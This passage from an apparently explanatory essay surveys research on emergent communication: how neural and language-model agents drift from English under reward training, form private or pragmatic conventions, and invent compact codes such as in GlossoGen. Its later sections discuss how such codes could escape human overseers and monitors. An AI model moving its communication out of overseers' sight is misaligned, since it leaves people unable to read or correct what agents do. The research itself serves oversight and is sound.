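In one code for the nine-object world, the colours are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and so are the shapes. The first symbol is the colour's number, and the second is the sum of the colour and shape numbers, less 3 if the sum is 3 or more. The second symbol means nothing by itself, because a 2 could go with any colour and any shape. But a listener that has learned to subtract can decode the message for an object it has never encountered. This code is one of the 362,880 possible codes, but not one of the 72 in which one symbol gives the colour and the other gives the shape.

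Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, built non-compositional codes by hand and found that networks could learn them at least as fast as compositional ones and use them equally well on new inputs. They suggest that the field's interest in compositional codes may be a human-centred bias, and that researchers should aim directly for the properties they want. That advice is reasonable when machines only need to coordinate, but less helpful when a person has to read the messages.

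The codes that agents actually invent are messier than the subtraction example. Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one that scored 0.70, close to the best they had. It used three positions with 100 symbols each to describe two attributes of 100 values, when two positions would have been enough. When they kept the third symbol of each message and shuffled the others, the listener still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. When they kept only the second symbol, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but combined with either of the others it raised accuracy on the matching attribute to 100%. Some symbols in the second and third positions stood for more than one value, and the first symbol showed which one was meant. A translator who matched those two positions to their attributes but missed the role of the first symbol would produce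 a dictionary that was usually right, and would not know which translations were wrong.

*Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (Auersperger and Pecina, 2022) disputes the conclusion from these results that structure is dispensable. It found that in simple games, agents did well on new combinations only when their codes were highly structured, according to *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a survey of about ten years of work. The survey also points out that the usual measures give low marks to synonyms and free word order, both of which occur in human languages. Some codes that look unstructured may have a kind of structure that nobody measured.

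### Limits on memory and on the channel

Task and Talk restricted what the agents could send and what they could remember. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, argue that these two limits favour different codes. With five colours and five shapes, a code that numbers the 25 combinations needs 5 bits per message and 25 entries in memory. A structured code, with separate signals for colour and shape, needs 6 bits per message, 3 for each signal, but only 10 entries. Structure saves memory but uses more bandwidth, so it should appear when the agents have little memory and ample bandwidth.

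One experiment used a million objects, each with six attributes of ten possible values, and messages of 19 to 25 bits. Giving every object its own number takes 20 bits, while encoding the attributes separately takes 4 bits each, or 24 in total. The smallest networks succeeded only when messages had at least 24 bits. Larger networks succeeded with fewer, so their codes could not have kept the attributes separate.

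The researchers also expected that large enough networks would memorise everything instead of using a structured code. One network with 971,400 parameters, or weights, did so, with 100% accuracy on training objects and 0% on new ones. But this was rare, and networks of up to 1.5 million parameters showed no general shift towards memorising. Resnick and colleagues could not say why. Bailey and colleagues take it as a sign that a structured code is sometimes easier to learn, even for a network large enough to memorise.

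Limiting the number of possible messages is riskier than the counting argument suggests. A channel with exactly as many messages as objects would be enough for a perfectly structured code, but Chaabouni and colleagues found that their agents could not learn to use such a channel in larger worlds. In worlds of 625 objects or more, even the successful runs with the smallest channels had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects. A small vocabulary combined with long messages seems to help. Bailey and colleagues consider it clearly necessary for agents to have fewer symbols than meanings, and they cite work in which longer messages made codes more compositional and larger vocabularies generally made them less so.

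### A cost on length

Common words tend to be shorter than rare ones in every human language that linguists have checked, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, looked for it in a game with 1,000 inputs. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long. With 40 symbols to choose from, successful agents sent messages that averaged 29.4 symbols, counting each message as often as it occurred. The best possible code would average 2.3, and English words average 3.7 letters by the same method. The most common inputs got the longest messages, the opposite of Zipf's law. (With 1,000 symbols, almost every message was close to the maximum length, and frequency made no significant difference.)

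Long messages help the listener, and the speaker isn't penalized for sending them. Even in untrained listener networks, the agents' long messages produced more widely separated internal states than shorter codes did, which makes the messages easier to tell apart. Much of the length came from repeating the same symbol, well beyond what its overall frequency would predict. The Facebook bots learned differently, but this is another reason not to assume that the repetitions in their transcript represented quantities.

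When Chaabouni and colleagues penalized the speaker slightly for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 symbols and common inputs got shorter messages. But fewer training runs succeeded, and when the penalty was heavy enough, the agents never learned to communicate.

A length penalty can also fail to shorten messages. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) ran almost the same game and replaced symbols one at a time to see which ones affected the listener. Messages averaged 29.6 symbols, but only about 3.3 of them mattered, and these were at the very end. The researchers then added a length penalty that took effect only while accuracy was high, so that the agents could first learn to communicate. The messages stayed long because shortening them disrupted the informative symbols at the end, which lowered accuracy and so weakened the penalty. The researchers also made the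 listener "impatient", so that it had to guess after every symbol and did better the sooner it was right. This moved the information to the front of the message. With both changes, the average fell to 5.5 symbols, about the same length as common words in four human languages.

None of this made the messages readable. The 1,000 inputs in both experiments had no attributes, such as colour or shape, for a compositional code to describe. Where objects have attributes, a length penalty can work against structure, because a structured message has to be long enough to cover each attribute. In their survey, Bailey and colleagues compare two experiments that seem to conflict. Mordatch and Abbeel gave agents a bonus for reusing a small set of symbols, and the codes became more compositional. Luna and colleagues used a penalty that also shortened the messages, and their agents got worse at describing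 new combinations. Bailey and colleagues attribute the difference to the pressure on length.

### New learners

An untrained listener has none of the habits that a pair of agents builds up over thousands of games. If a speaker regularly has to teach untrained listeners, a code that is quick to learn has an advantage. Structured codes are quick to learn because each symbol appears with many different objects, which is why four messages were enough to work out the code for nine.

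Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, periodically replaced the listener with an untrained one. Communication succeeded about 97% of the time either way, but as training went on, the code became easier to teach with replacements and harder to teach without them. According to Bailey and colleagues, the effect on structure was largest when the researchers replaced every listener at once. In a later experiment, Yi and colleagues found that replacing the speakers too worked even better.

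In a 2020 experiment, Chaabouni and colleagues took speakers that had already developed codes and trained new listeners to understand them. The more closely a code tied each position in a message to one attribute, the faster the new listeners learned it. The correlation was 0.87 for listeners of the original design, 0.71 for much smaller ones and 0.35 for a different kind of network. They conclude that a structured code may arise by luck but is then more likely to survive and spread.

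This seems to conflict with Kharitonov and Baroni's hand-built codes, which lacked structure but were still easy to learn. The explanation may be that those codes followed a simple rule. New learners may favour any rule their networks can easily learn, and using a separate symbol for each attribute is one such rule, of the kind that people recognise.

Ease of learning is not enough either, because the easiest code to learn uses one message for everything. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) recounts a 2015 argument by Simon Kirby and colleagues that a language becomes compositional only under pressure both to be learnable and to tell meanings apart. Some researchers have since adapted iterated learning, the repeated handover of a language to new learners, for agents that start with English.

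New learners may also help by preventing listeners from adapting too closely to one speaker, a tendency that Rita, Tallec and colleagues found in work the survey describes. Standard techniques such as dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, also prevent this. They made codes more compositional too, though less so than replacing the listener did. In games with images, however, Perkins found that replacing agents increased topographic similarity, but accuracy on new objects sometimes fell as similarity rose.

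### Larger populations

A larger population should push agents towards a common code, because an agent with many partners cannot rely on habits it has formed with one of them. There is some evidence for this. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained larger groups, with rounds of self-interaction, neighbouring agents ended up with more similar codes than distant ones. But a common code can still be unreadable to outsiders, because the relabelling argument applies to a thousand agents as well as to two, as long as they all relabel together.

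Cogswell and colleagues got more compositional codes from a population of agents playing the game Task and Talk. But they also kept replacing experienced agents with untrained ones, so their result is as much evidence for the effect of new learners as for the effect of population size.

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), compositional codes appeared in 54% of training runs with two agents and in all 80 runs with four, and accuracy on unseen cases rose from 79% to 98%. However, each agent observes a different part of the input and has its own channel, so adding agents splits the description into more parts before any code has formed. That may be a useful way to design a system, but the results are little evidence of what happens when a population gains more interchangeable partners. Bailey and colleagues still list games with many agents among the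 settings that researchers have hardly explored.

### How far the findings reach

Agents' codes remain less structured than human languages. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) found that human languages had considerably higher topographic similarity. It also found that the agents often packed several grammatical attributes into one unit, as English does with the "-s" in "walks", which marks person, number and tense together. Human languages therefore don't meet the standard of one position per attribute either, and a code that falls short of it can still be learnable.

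Almost all of this evidence comes from small networks in simple worlds. Bailey and colleagues checked the published code and estimate that most of the speakers had fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of an image-recognition model meant for phones. They warn that a pressure that produces structure in small networks may have no effect, or even do harm, in larger ones.

Language models are far larger, and they can play these games too. *From Signals to Structure* describes a 2025 experiment in which language models passed an invented code down through generations. At first each signal named a whole object, but over time the signals came to be built from parts, much as happens with human learners. According to the survey, though, language models are poor subjects for studying how structure first arises, because they have already read vast amounts of compositional language.

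## How reward pulls a trained language away from English

An agent that starts out writing English can lose it quickly when researchers then train it with a task reward. The reward does not penalise English, but the agent has no reason to keep using it once another wording scores just as well.

### The update rule

A speaker that writes sentences chooses one word at a time, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. For sentences, the Reinforce rule therefore becomes

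change in weights ∝ (*r* − *b*) × Σ ∇ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *x*, earlier words)

Here *x* is what the speaker sees, *wᵢ* is the *i*-th word it wrote, *r* is the speaker's score and *b* is its average score. The score can be either 1 or 0, or it can be graded. *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) uses a graded score, the log of the probability that the listener gives to the correct meaning.

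Imitation learning, which taught the speaker English in the first place, uses almost the same formula:

change in weights ∝ Σ ∇ log *p*(*hᵢ* | *x*, earlier words)

The difference is that *hᵢ* is a word that a person wrote, so imitation makes people's words more probable, while reward training changes the probability of the speaker's own words. In the reward formula, *p* comes from the speaker, *r* from the listener and *b* from past games. None of them measures how close the words are to English. The speaker's only source of English is the weights it started with, and every update changes those weights. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a general version of this for single models that reason in text. It shows that drift has a finite limit under imitation but not under a reward for correct answers.

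Suppose a speaker describes photographs to a listener. For a picture of a child on a rock, it writes "a child on a rock" 99 times in 100 and "a punk on a rock" once. The listener picks the right photograph 80% of the time when it reads "child". Suppose the speaker writes "punk" and the listener still succeeds, because only one of the photographs has a rock in it. A success scores 1, which is above the average of about 0.8, so the update makes "punk" a little more probable for pictures of children. If the listener is learning too, it also comes to associate "punk" with children, and the next "punk" is more likely to succeed.

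What happens after that depends on which word scores better. If *q* is the probability that the speaker writes "punk", and "child" is the only alternative, then

average push towards "punk" ∝ *q*(1 − *q*) × (score with "punk" − score with "child")

The push toward "punk" is negative while "child" scores better, and most odd words disappear then. But a speaker can try thousands of words by chance, and some may suit the listener better than the English word does. For example, "child" competes with "boy", "girl" and "kid", while "punk" has few other uses in captions. If the listener reaches 90% accuracy on "punk", the push turns positive. It is also 25 times stronger when the speaker uses the two words equally often than when it writes "punk" once in 100 times, so the change speeds up.

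As the speaker uses "punk" more often, the listener gets less practice with "child", and its other updates can disturb what it knew about the word. Once "child" works only 60% of the time, a speaker that went back to "child" would lose points, and so would a listener that went back to the ordinary meaning of "punk". The new usage has become a convention in Lewis's sense. The numbers are invented, but *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a pair of agents that did come to use "punk" for "child".

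### Fixed and learning listeners

The relabelling argument works only if the listener learns alongside the speaker, because each use of "punk" can then raise the word's score. A fixed listener keeps interpreting words as it learned to from English, so the difference in scores between "punk" and "child" never changes.

A fixed listener keeps a speaker's language English only if it responds correctly to nothing else, and neural listeners respond confidently to a lot of nonsense. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained speakers to identify one of three pictures of coloured shapes. The speakers learned only from the choices of a fixed listener, which had been trained on correct descriptions. Speakers limited to the 15 words in those descriptions did well, and a second listener not used in their training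 chose the right picture 80% of the time. Other speakers could use all 51,000 or so word pieces in the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2. Their own listener chose the right picture in 94% of new games, but an unfamiliar listener did so in 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the word pieces these speakers used had anything to do with shapes or colours.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. The listener had never seen most of the vocabulary in training, yet responded to unfamiliar strings with high confidence, and the speakers found strings that happened to produce the right answer. Training against the average of up to 30 listeners helped, because separately trained listeners respond similarly to English but not to nonsense. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners closed as the group grew. With 30 listeners,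 48% of the speakers' word pieces came from the shape and colour vocabulary.

### Measuring drift in a translation game

Drift is hard to measure in most games because nobody can say exactly what a message should have been. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using translation. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent, which never sees the French, translates the English into German. The researchers had captions in all three languages for about 30,000 photographs, so they could compare the English message and the German result with what people had written. They used the English captions only to measure drift, not to train the agents on this task.

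The researchers first trained both agents as ordinary translation models on TED talks, then trained them together on the captions. The German agent learned from the correct German sentence. The French agent's reward was the log probability that the German agent assigned to that sentence. This reward did not penalize long messages, and the French agent tended to repeat itself, so the researchers capped each message at the length of the French original.

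The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. During reward training, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The table also shows the results of adding one or both of two constraints to the reward.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
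|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With the same language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With a language model of image captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With the same language model and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

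Most of the improvement in German did not depend on drift. When the French agent stayed fixed and only its partner learned, German BLEU reached 22.37 with the English unchanged, presumably because the German agent was adapting to captions. Letting the English drift added about two more points, but the runs with more readable English scored higher still, so good performance in this game did not require drift. Lee and colleagues think the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents could develop.

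The first constraint rewarded the French agent for writing probable English, as judged by a separate language model:

reward = log *p*(German sentence | message) + *β* log *p*(message)

The number *β* sets how much fluency counts. The second constraint rewarded messages that fitted the photograph, as scored by a model that matches captions to pictures. This is a form of grounding, since it ties the words to something outside the exchange.

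### Why fluency does not preserve meaning

The fluency term, log *p*(message), depends only on the message, so "A dog on a rock" earns the same bonus whether the French sentence was about a dog or a child. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to convey two elephants and a lion and sends "democracy is a political system". The message is good English, and it could even succeed if the partner had learned what it stood for.

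Their word counts show the same problem in the trained agents. The researchers used TED talks to check how often the French agent produced a word that was in the reference translation. Adding the language model raised the rate for determiners, such as "the" and "a", from 57% to 72%. The rate for nouns barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and the rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The language model had restored much of the grammar but little of the content. When they also added images, the rate for adjectives recovered to 33% and the rate for verbs rose from 18% to 26%.

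One photograph shows an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. With the task reward alone, the French agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table". Its partner still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt. With the language model added, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks, which are common in the text language models learn from. This message was much easier for a person to read, but both it and the German sentence left out the colour. With both constraints, the agent wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

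In the run with the task reward alone, the agents used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the reference had "child", although nothing in their training data linked the two words. The researchers saw fewer such swaps with the language model and none when they added images.

The evidence that images help is weaker than the evidence that the language model helps. Adding images to a language model raised English BLEU by between one and two points, but runs with identical settings could differ by about as much. A statistical test found the improvement significant, but it compared sentences from a single run of each type, so it is weak evidence of how another set of runs would turn out.

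The evidence for the drift itself is stronger. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) repeated the translation game with a different training method, in which the German agent's error signal passes back to the French agent through the words. German BLEU rose by 11.32 points and English BLEU fell by 10.2, so the drift does not depend on the Reinforce rule.

### Speakers tested on people

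BLEU measures how similar a text is to a reference, not whether a listener understands it. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested their speakers on human listeners. They used cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with about six human captions per picture. The speaker saw two pictures and described one, and the listener had to choose the right one. Both agents got a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

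The researchers trained each speaker together with its own listener, which they call the joint listener. They tested the speaker with the joint listener, with a fixed listener trained on human captions, and with people, who made 400 choices for each speaker. The table gives the success rates on pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
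|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols, no English | 98% | not tested | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioning model, then reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reranker, product of experts | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The captioning model had only learned to describe single pictures, and it ignored the second picture. Training it on the reward raised its results with its partner from 77% to 82% but lowered its results with people from 78% to 62%. For a picture with a tent, it wrote "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. A KL penalty, which lowers the speaker's reward as its word probabilities move away from those of the original captioning model, limited the damage. So did training on captions and reward at the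 same time. Speakers trained in these two ways still did worse with people than the captioning model did before it played the game.

The speaker with invented symbols did best with the joint listener, but people could not understand it at all. The fixed listener was a much better guide, and its choices significantly predicted those of people. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four of the speakers, using the fixed listener to provide the reward. Success with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for one of the rerankers. It hardly changed for the other reranker, and it fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together.

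### Choosing among sentences from a frozen model

The rerankers did best with people because the reward could not change how they wrote. The researchers froze the captioning model and had it draft 20 captions for the target picture. A small additional network then chose one to send, and only this network learned from the reward.

They tried two ways of choosing a draft. The "product of experts" version scores how well each draft fits the combination of target and distractor, and can also include the draft's probability under the captioning model, though the version in the table does not. The "noisy channel" version multiplies that probability by an estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the draft. It reached 86% with people, which was significantly better than the captioning model and about as good as the 87% for human captions that the researchers had selected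 for sharing few words with the other picture's captions.

Reranking can only choose among the drafts, so if none of the 20 mentions what distinguishes the pictures, the reward cannot add it. Lazaridou and colleagues expected this to be a serious limitation for general language models such as GPT-2, whose drafts might not fit the situation at all. Freezing the writer also does not keep the meaning of its words constant for the listener, as a later test with human captions showed.

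### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Two pictures can illustrate the differences. The target shows a girl feeding a duck by a pond, and the other shows the same girl feeding the duck in a farmyard.

In structural drift, messages stop being fluent or grammatical. The speaker might write "girl pond pond duck feed pond". This drift is measured by the log probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the message, and lower values mean more drift. The captioning model scored −8.6 and the "camping camping" speaker scored −442.

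In semantic drift, the sentence stays fluent but its words lose their ordinary meanings. The speaker might write "a girl is feeding a duck by a bus" because the speaker and listener have come to use "bus" for a pond. In the experiment, one of the rerankers described a tent on the ground as "in the tree". To measure this drift, the researchers computed the log probability of the message given the target picture, using a language model that also takes the picture as input. They also counted the words and three-word sequences that the message shared with human captions.

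In pragmatic drift, the speaker and listener interpret a sentence in a way that an outside reader would not. The speaker might write "a girl is feeding a duck", which is good English and true of both pictures. But the pair use that sentence only for the picture with a pond, so the listener chooses correctly while a person has to guess. The researchers measured this drift roughly by subtracting the speaker's success rate with people from its success rate with the joint listener.

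Pragmatic drift is the last kind a reader would notice. A reader can spot structural drift from the text alone, and semantic drift by comparing the text with the picture, but a message with only pragmatic drift is fluent and matches the picture. The only sign is that the listener keeps choosing correctly from messages that don't give it enough information, and someone who sees a single game would put that down to luck.

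To test whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself, the researchers replaced the drafts with captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When only the choosing network and the listener's ordinary language and picture layers could learn, people scored 92% and the joint listener 88%. When the reward could also change both agents' image-recognition networks, the joint listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. The gap opened mainly because the joint listener improved by eight points, while people's results fell by only four. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still chose the right one. The researchers suggest that the sentence might have meant that Mike's hat was yellow or that the picture was darker, but they did not establish which.

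The measures of the three kinds of drift overlap more than their definitions do. The "camping camping" speaker also had by far the worst semantic score, because ungrammatical text is improbable whatever the picture shows. A good message can score badly on the structural measure because it is unusual. The noisy-channel reranker scored −10.0 on that measure, slightly worse than the captioning model, but people understood it better. The gap between the joint listener and people reflects all three kinds of drift, so it isolates pragmatic drift only when the messages are known to be fluent and true.

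### What later work has confirmed and changed

These agents were small recurrent networks, a design that transformers have since replaced in language models, and they had learned little English beyond that of captions and talks. Later researchers mainly looked for better constraints. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that training on a mix of imitation and reward could still collapse in its late stages. Brandizzi's review shows that most of this work measured drift with automatic scores such as BLEU, which cannot detect when agents give a good sentence a private meaning.

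Drift need not make a language worse. Lian and colleagues taught agents two miniature languages and then rewarded them for being understood. In one language the word order was free, so listeners often could not tell who was chasing whom unless an optional marker identified the object. In the other, the order was fixed and the marker was redundant. Human languages tend to rely on either word order or markers, and the agents' languages drifted from the ones they had learned towards the same trade-off, although some details differed from experiments with people.

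The closest modern counterpart to the translation game uses large language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that is meant to show what a model is computing. One model receives a list of numbers from inside a language model and writes an English description. A second model tries to recover the numbers from the description, and the reward depends on how close it gets. The two models learn together, and a description can score well on recovery without being readable or true.

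In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. This resembles structural drift, except that the first model had never seen such numbers as input and wrote nonsense from the start. The researchers then added an initial stage that trained both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. They also added a KL penalty, which lowers the first model's reward when its writing moves away from the style it had after that stage (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The descriptions stayed readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably make them degenerate, but have not seen this happen.

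Readable descriptions can still be false, as they could in 2019. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which one such system started out writing implausible descriptions. After training, it recovered the numbers almost as well as a standard system, explaining 68% of their variance against 70%, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard system. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers rewarded truth directly, much as Lee and colleagues had done with photographs. They added a reward for claims that a judge could verify from the text the model had been reading and a penalty for false ones, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. But when they applied this reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague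 and full of hedges, so the researchers now use it only briefly at the end.

Denamganaï also tested for private conventions. He first proved that the relabelling argument applies to these systems, so the score for recovering the numbers cannot reveal a private code. He then gave descriptions of conversations to two readers, the writer's training partner and a reader from a different system. Each had to use the description to pick out the true account of the conversation from among altered versions. If the writer and its partner had private conventions, the partner should have done better than the reader from the other system.

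For a system built on the Qwen model, the partner had no advantage over the outside reader. For one built on Gemma, the descriptions helped the partner 12.2 points more than the outside reader, on a scale where 0 means the description was no more useful than one from another conversation and 100 means a perfect score. But when Denamganaï reworded the true descriptions, the outside reader came out 18 points ahead, and he has no explanation for the reversal.

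## Shorthand among language-model agents

The speakers in the translation and picture games lost their English because training changed their weights. Agents built on large language models can also develop a code while their weights stay fixed, because a language model chooses each word in light of all the text in its input. Write *w* for the weights, *x* for what the agent has to convey, and *h* for the rest of its input, such as its instructions, earlier messages and any notes it has kept. The probability that it sends message *m* is then

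*p*(*m* | *x*, *h*; *w*)

Reward training changes *w*. During a conversation *w* stays the same, but *h* changes with every message, so a phrase that was very unlikely on the first day can become very likely by the third.

Suppose one agent proposes a "cold read" of a document and explains that it means a check by someone with no stake in the result. The next agent's input now contains the phrase and its definition. If that agent agrees to arrange a cold read, a third agent finds the phrase twice. Language models tend to reuse wording they have just read, so each use makes another more likely. A few days later the definition may have dropped out of the recent messages, while the phrase appears in dozens of them. The agents can still work out what it means from those uses or from their notes. A person who opens the log at that point finds a phrase that nobody explains. (The scene is invented,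 but agents in one of the experiments below did use "cold read" in this sense.)

Agents develop shorthand much faster than networks drift in training. The networks in the first photograph game trained for 50,000 games, whereas a language model can pick up a new term from a single definition. A model whose weights have drifted carries its new habits into every later conversation, but an agent with fixed weights can use shorthand with its teammates and plain English with a person, and a fresh copy of the same model starts without the shorthand. New wording also doesn't have to improve the agents' score, since it may spread only because they keep reading it. A KL penalty can't stop this during the conversation, because the penalty acts on weight updates and there are none.

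*From Signals to Structure* compares memory designs for language-model agents whose weights are frozen, so they can adapt only by reasoning about what is in their input. It suggests that memory design may be the main difference between agents that learn to coordinate and those that don't. An agent that sees only the latest message cannot keep to a usage from earlier in the exchange.

### Codes that researchers asked for

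Language models follow instructions, so a researcher can ask them to invent a new code. If they do, this shows that they can invent one, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do unasked. This limit applies to the compact reasoning notations in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, because the models were asked to invent a notation that saves computation.

*Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2025) had language models learn artificial, unstructured languages and use them in a referential game. The languages gained enough structure for two models to communicate successfully. They became easier to learn when they were passed on to new learners, but this transmission could also produce "non-humanlike degenerate vocabularies". A vocabulary is degenerate when the same word covers many meanings. The result fits Kirby's argument that pressure to be learnable is not enough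 by itself.

### How a group settles on a name

In other experiments, researchers ask a group to name something but let the group choose the name. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, traces this work back to a model he and his colleagues published in 2006 under the same title. Simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for a thing and learned from each encounter. No agent could see the whole group, yet competing names could give way to a single shared one, and the shift to agreement became sharper as the group grew. In 2015, he and Damon Centola ran a version in which people named a face and earned a reward when they chose the same name as their partner. One name took over when anyone could meet anyone, but local names could persist when people met only certain partners.

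In 2025, Baronchelli and his colleagues gave language models a related task, and shared conventions formed again. They also found that a group could develop a bias that its members did not have individually. An invented example shows how this can happen. Agents choose between the names A and B, and an agent with no memories picks each half the time, so a test of one agent finds no preference. But an agent that remembers one success with each name picks A 55% of the time. Once the agents have mixed memories, they use A slightly more, so A succeeds more often and more agents remember it. The group may end up using A almost every time. Later work by the same researchers found that changing the number of agents could strengthen, create or reverse a bias.

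The game required these agents to agree on a name. The two most discussed experiments of September 2026 gave agents other tasks, with no instruction to invent words.

### GlossoGen

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would move away from English when they had a practical reason to. GlossoGen is a platform for such experiments, and by default its agents cannot run code or reach anything outside the scenario. The main scenario is SaveVeyru, the task with the sick alien and the distant doctor.

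A Veyru is an imaginary cube-shaped creature that gives off sounds and colours. The agent at its side knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and the doctor cannot observe the patient, so this is a two-way signalling game. The doctor also needs to hear how the patient responded to each instruction before choosing the next one. A careful English description takes time, and delay harms the patient. An imaginary patient also helps the experiment, since models have read plenty of real medical abbreviations but presumably none for a Veyru's symptoms.

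The agents play repeated rounds. Between rounds they may have what the researchers call a "postmortem", in which they can agree on how to communicate next time. Unlike the players in Lewis's signalling game, these agents already share a language, English, and can use it to plan a replacement.

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), an article on the Indian news site ummid.com, describes an experiment in which an instruction that started as a full English sentence had become "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent understood it and acted on it. The agents also developed their own language in a second GlossoGen scenario, a spot-the-difference game shown in the Schmidt Sciences post.

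The shortening may save a language model less than it appears to, because models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while an unfamiliar five-character string can take several. How much the agents gained would depend on whether the task penalized characters, tokens or messages.

### Structure in the new languages

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the languages as compositional and "morphologically productive". Morphology is the way words are built from smaller parts, and it is productive if speakers can use it to make new words that others understand. English speakers who had never heard "unfollowable" could work out its meaning from "un-", "follow" and "-able". Suppose two agents write "R2" for pressing the red side twice and "B3" for pressing the blue side three times. If one then writes "B2" for the first time and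 the other presses the blue side twice, the system is productive.

That code is invented, and the string "@D8fB" alone doesn't show whether it works the same way. Each character might stand for something, or the whole string might be a label for one instruction. To find out, a reader would need other strings from the same agents and a record of what each agent saw and did. The most quoted example therefore doesn't support the claim about structure, which depends on the researchers' analysis of the languages.

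The researchers also report that these languages are incomprehensible to humans, which is consistent with their having compositional structure. In the world of nine objects described earlier, even the structured codes were unreadable on sight, but four messages were enough to work one out. Compositional structure would make an overseer's job easier once somebody had started a dictionary. It is also less surprising here than in small networks that begin with random weights, because a language model has been trained on enormous amounts of human language and can apply the word-building patterns it learned to symbols of its own.

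The postmortems may also help an overseer understand the shorthand. GlossoGen records everything, so if the agents discuss their new conventions in English, the record contains definitions. An overseer who had only the messages from the later rounds would find them much harder to interpret. The postmortems would stop being useful if the agents began to hold them in the new language too.

### What it takes to start one, and to join

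The researchers found that a new language appeared only with pressure to be efficient, a postmortem and a strong model. Agents on less capable models did not invent one.

Lewis's game helps explain the first two. English is already a convention that works for both agents. If the agent beside the patient starts abbreviating on its own, the doctor may misread the symptom and the patient may get worse, so neither agent has much reason to switch alone. A postmortem lets them switch together. Without a penalty for taking time, they would gain nothing even by switching together. The need for a strong model is harder to interpret, because devising a code, remembering it and applying it without errors are different skills, and a weaker model could lack any of them.

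Learning an existing language was much easier than starting one. New agents took an active part in learning the language, which they picked up without lessons by seeing it used. Agents on weaker models could do this too, including models that could not have started a language. *GlossoGen* treats this as a sign that language models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what it inherits and the group gains skills that no member could have developed alone.

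A weaker model that always writes plain English in a team of its own kind could adopt an opaque code within hours of joining a team that includes a stronger model. Safety tests of single models or teams of identical models would miss this.

Nobody told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them from anyone. But the scenario made English expensive and regularly gave the agents a chance to plan something cheaper. The experiment shows that capable models will take that chance. It is weaker evidence about agents that are under no such pressure. Commercial agents are often under some pressure to economize because their operators usually pay by the token, although the agents may never see the bill.

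### Emergence World 2

The New York company Emergence instead ran agents for a long time with no particular task. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests give agents one task and a score within hours, while real autonomous systems may run for weeks or months. They built a simulated town where agents could develop habits. In the first season, fifty agents lived in five separate worlds for 15 days.

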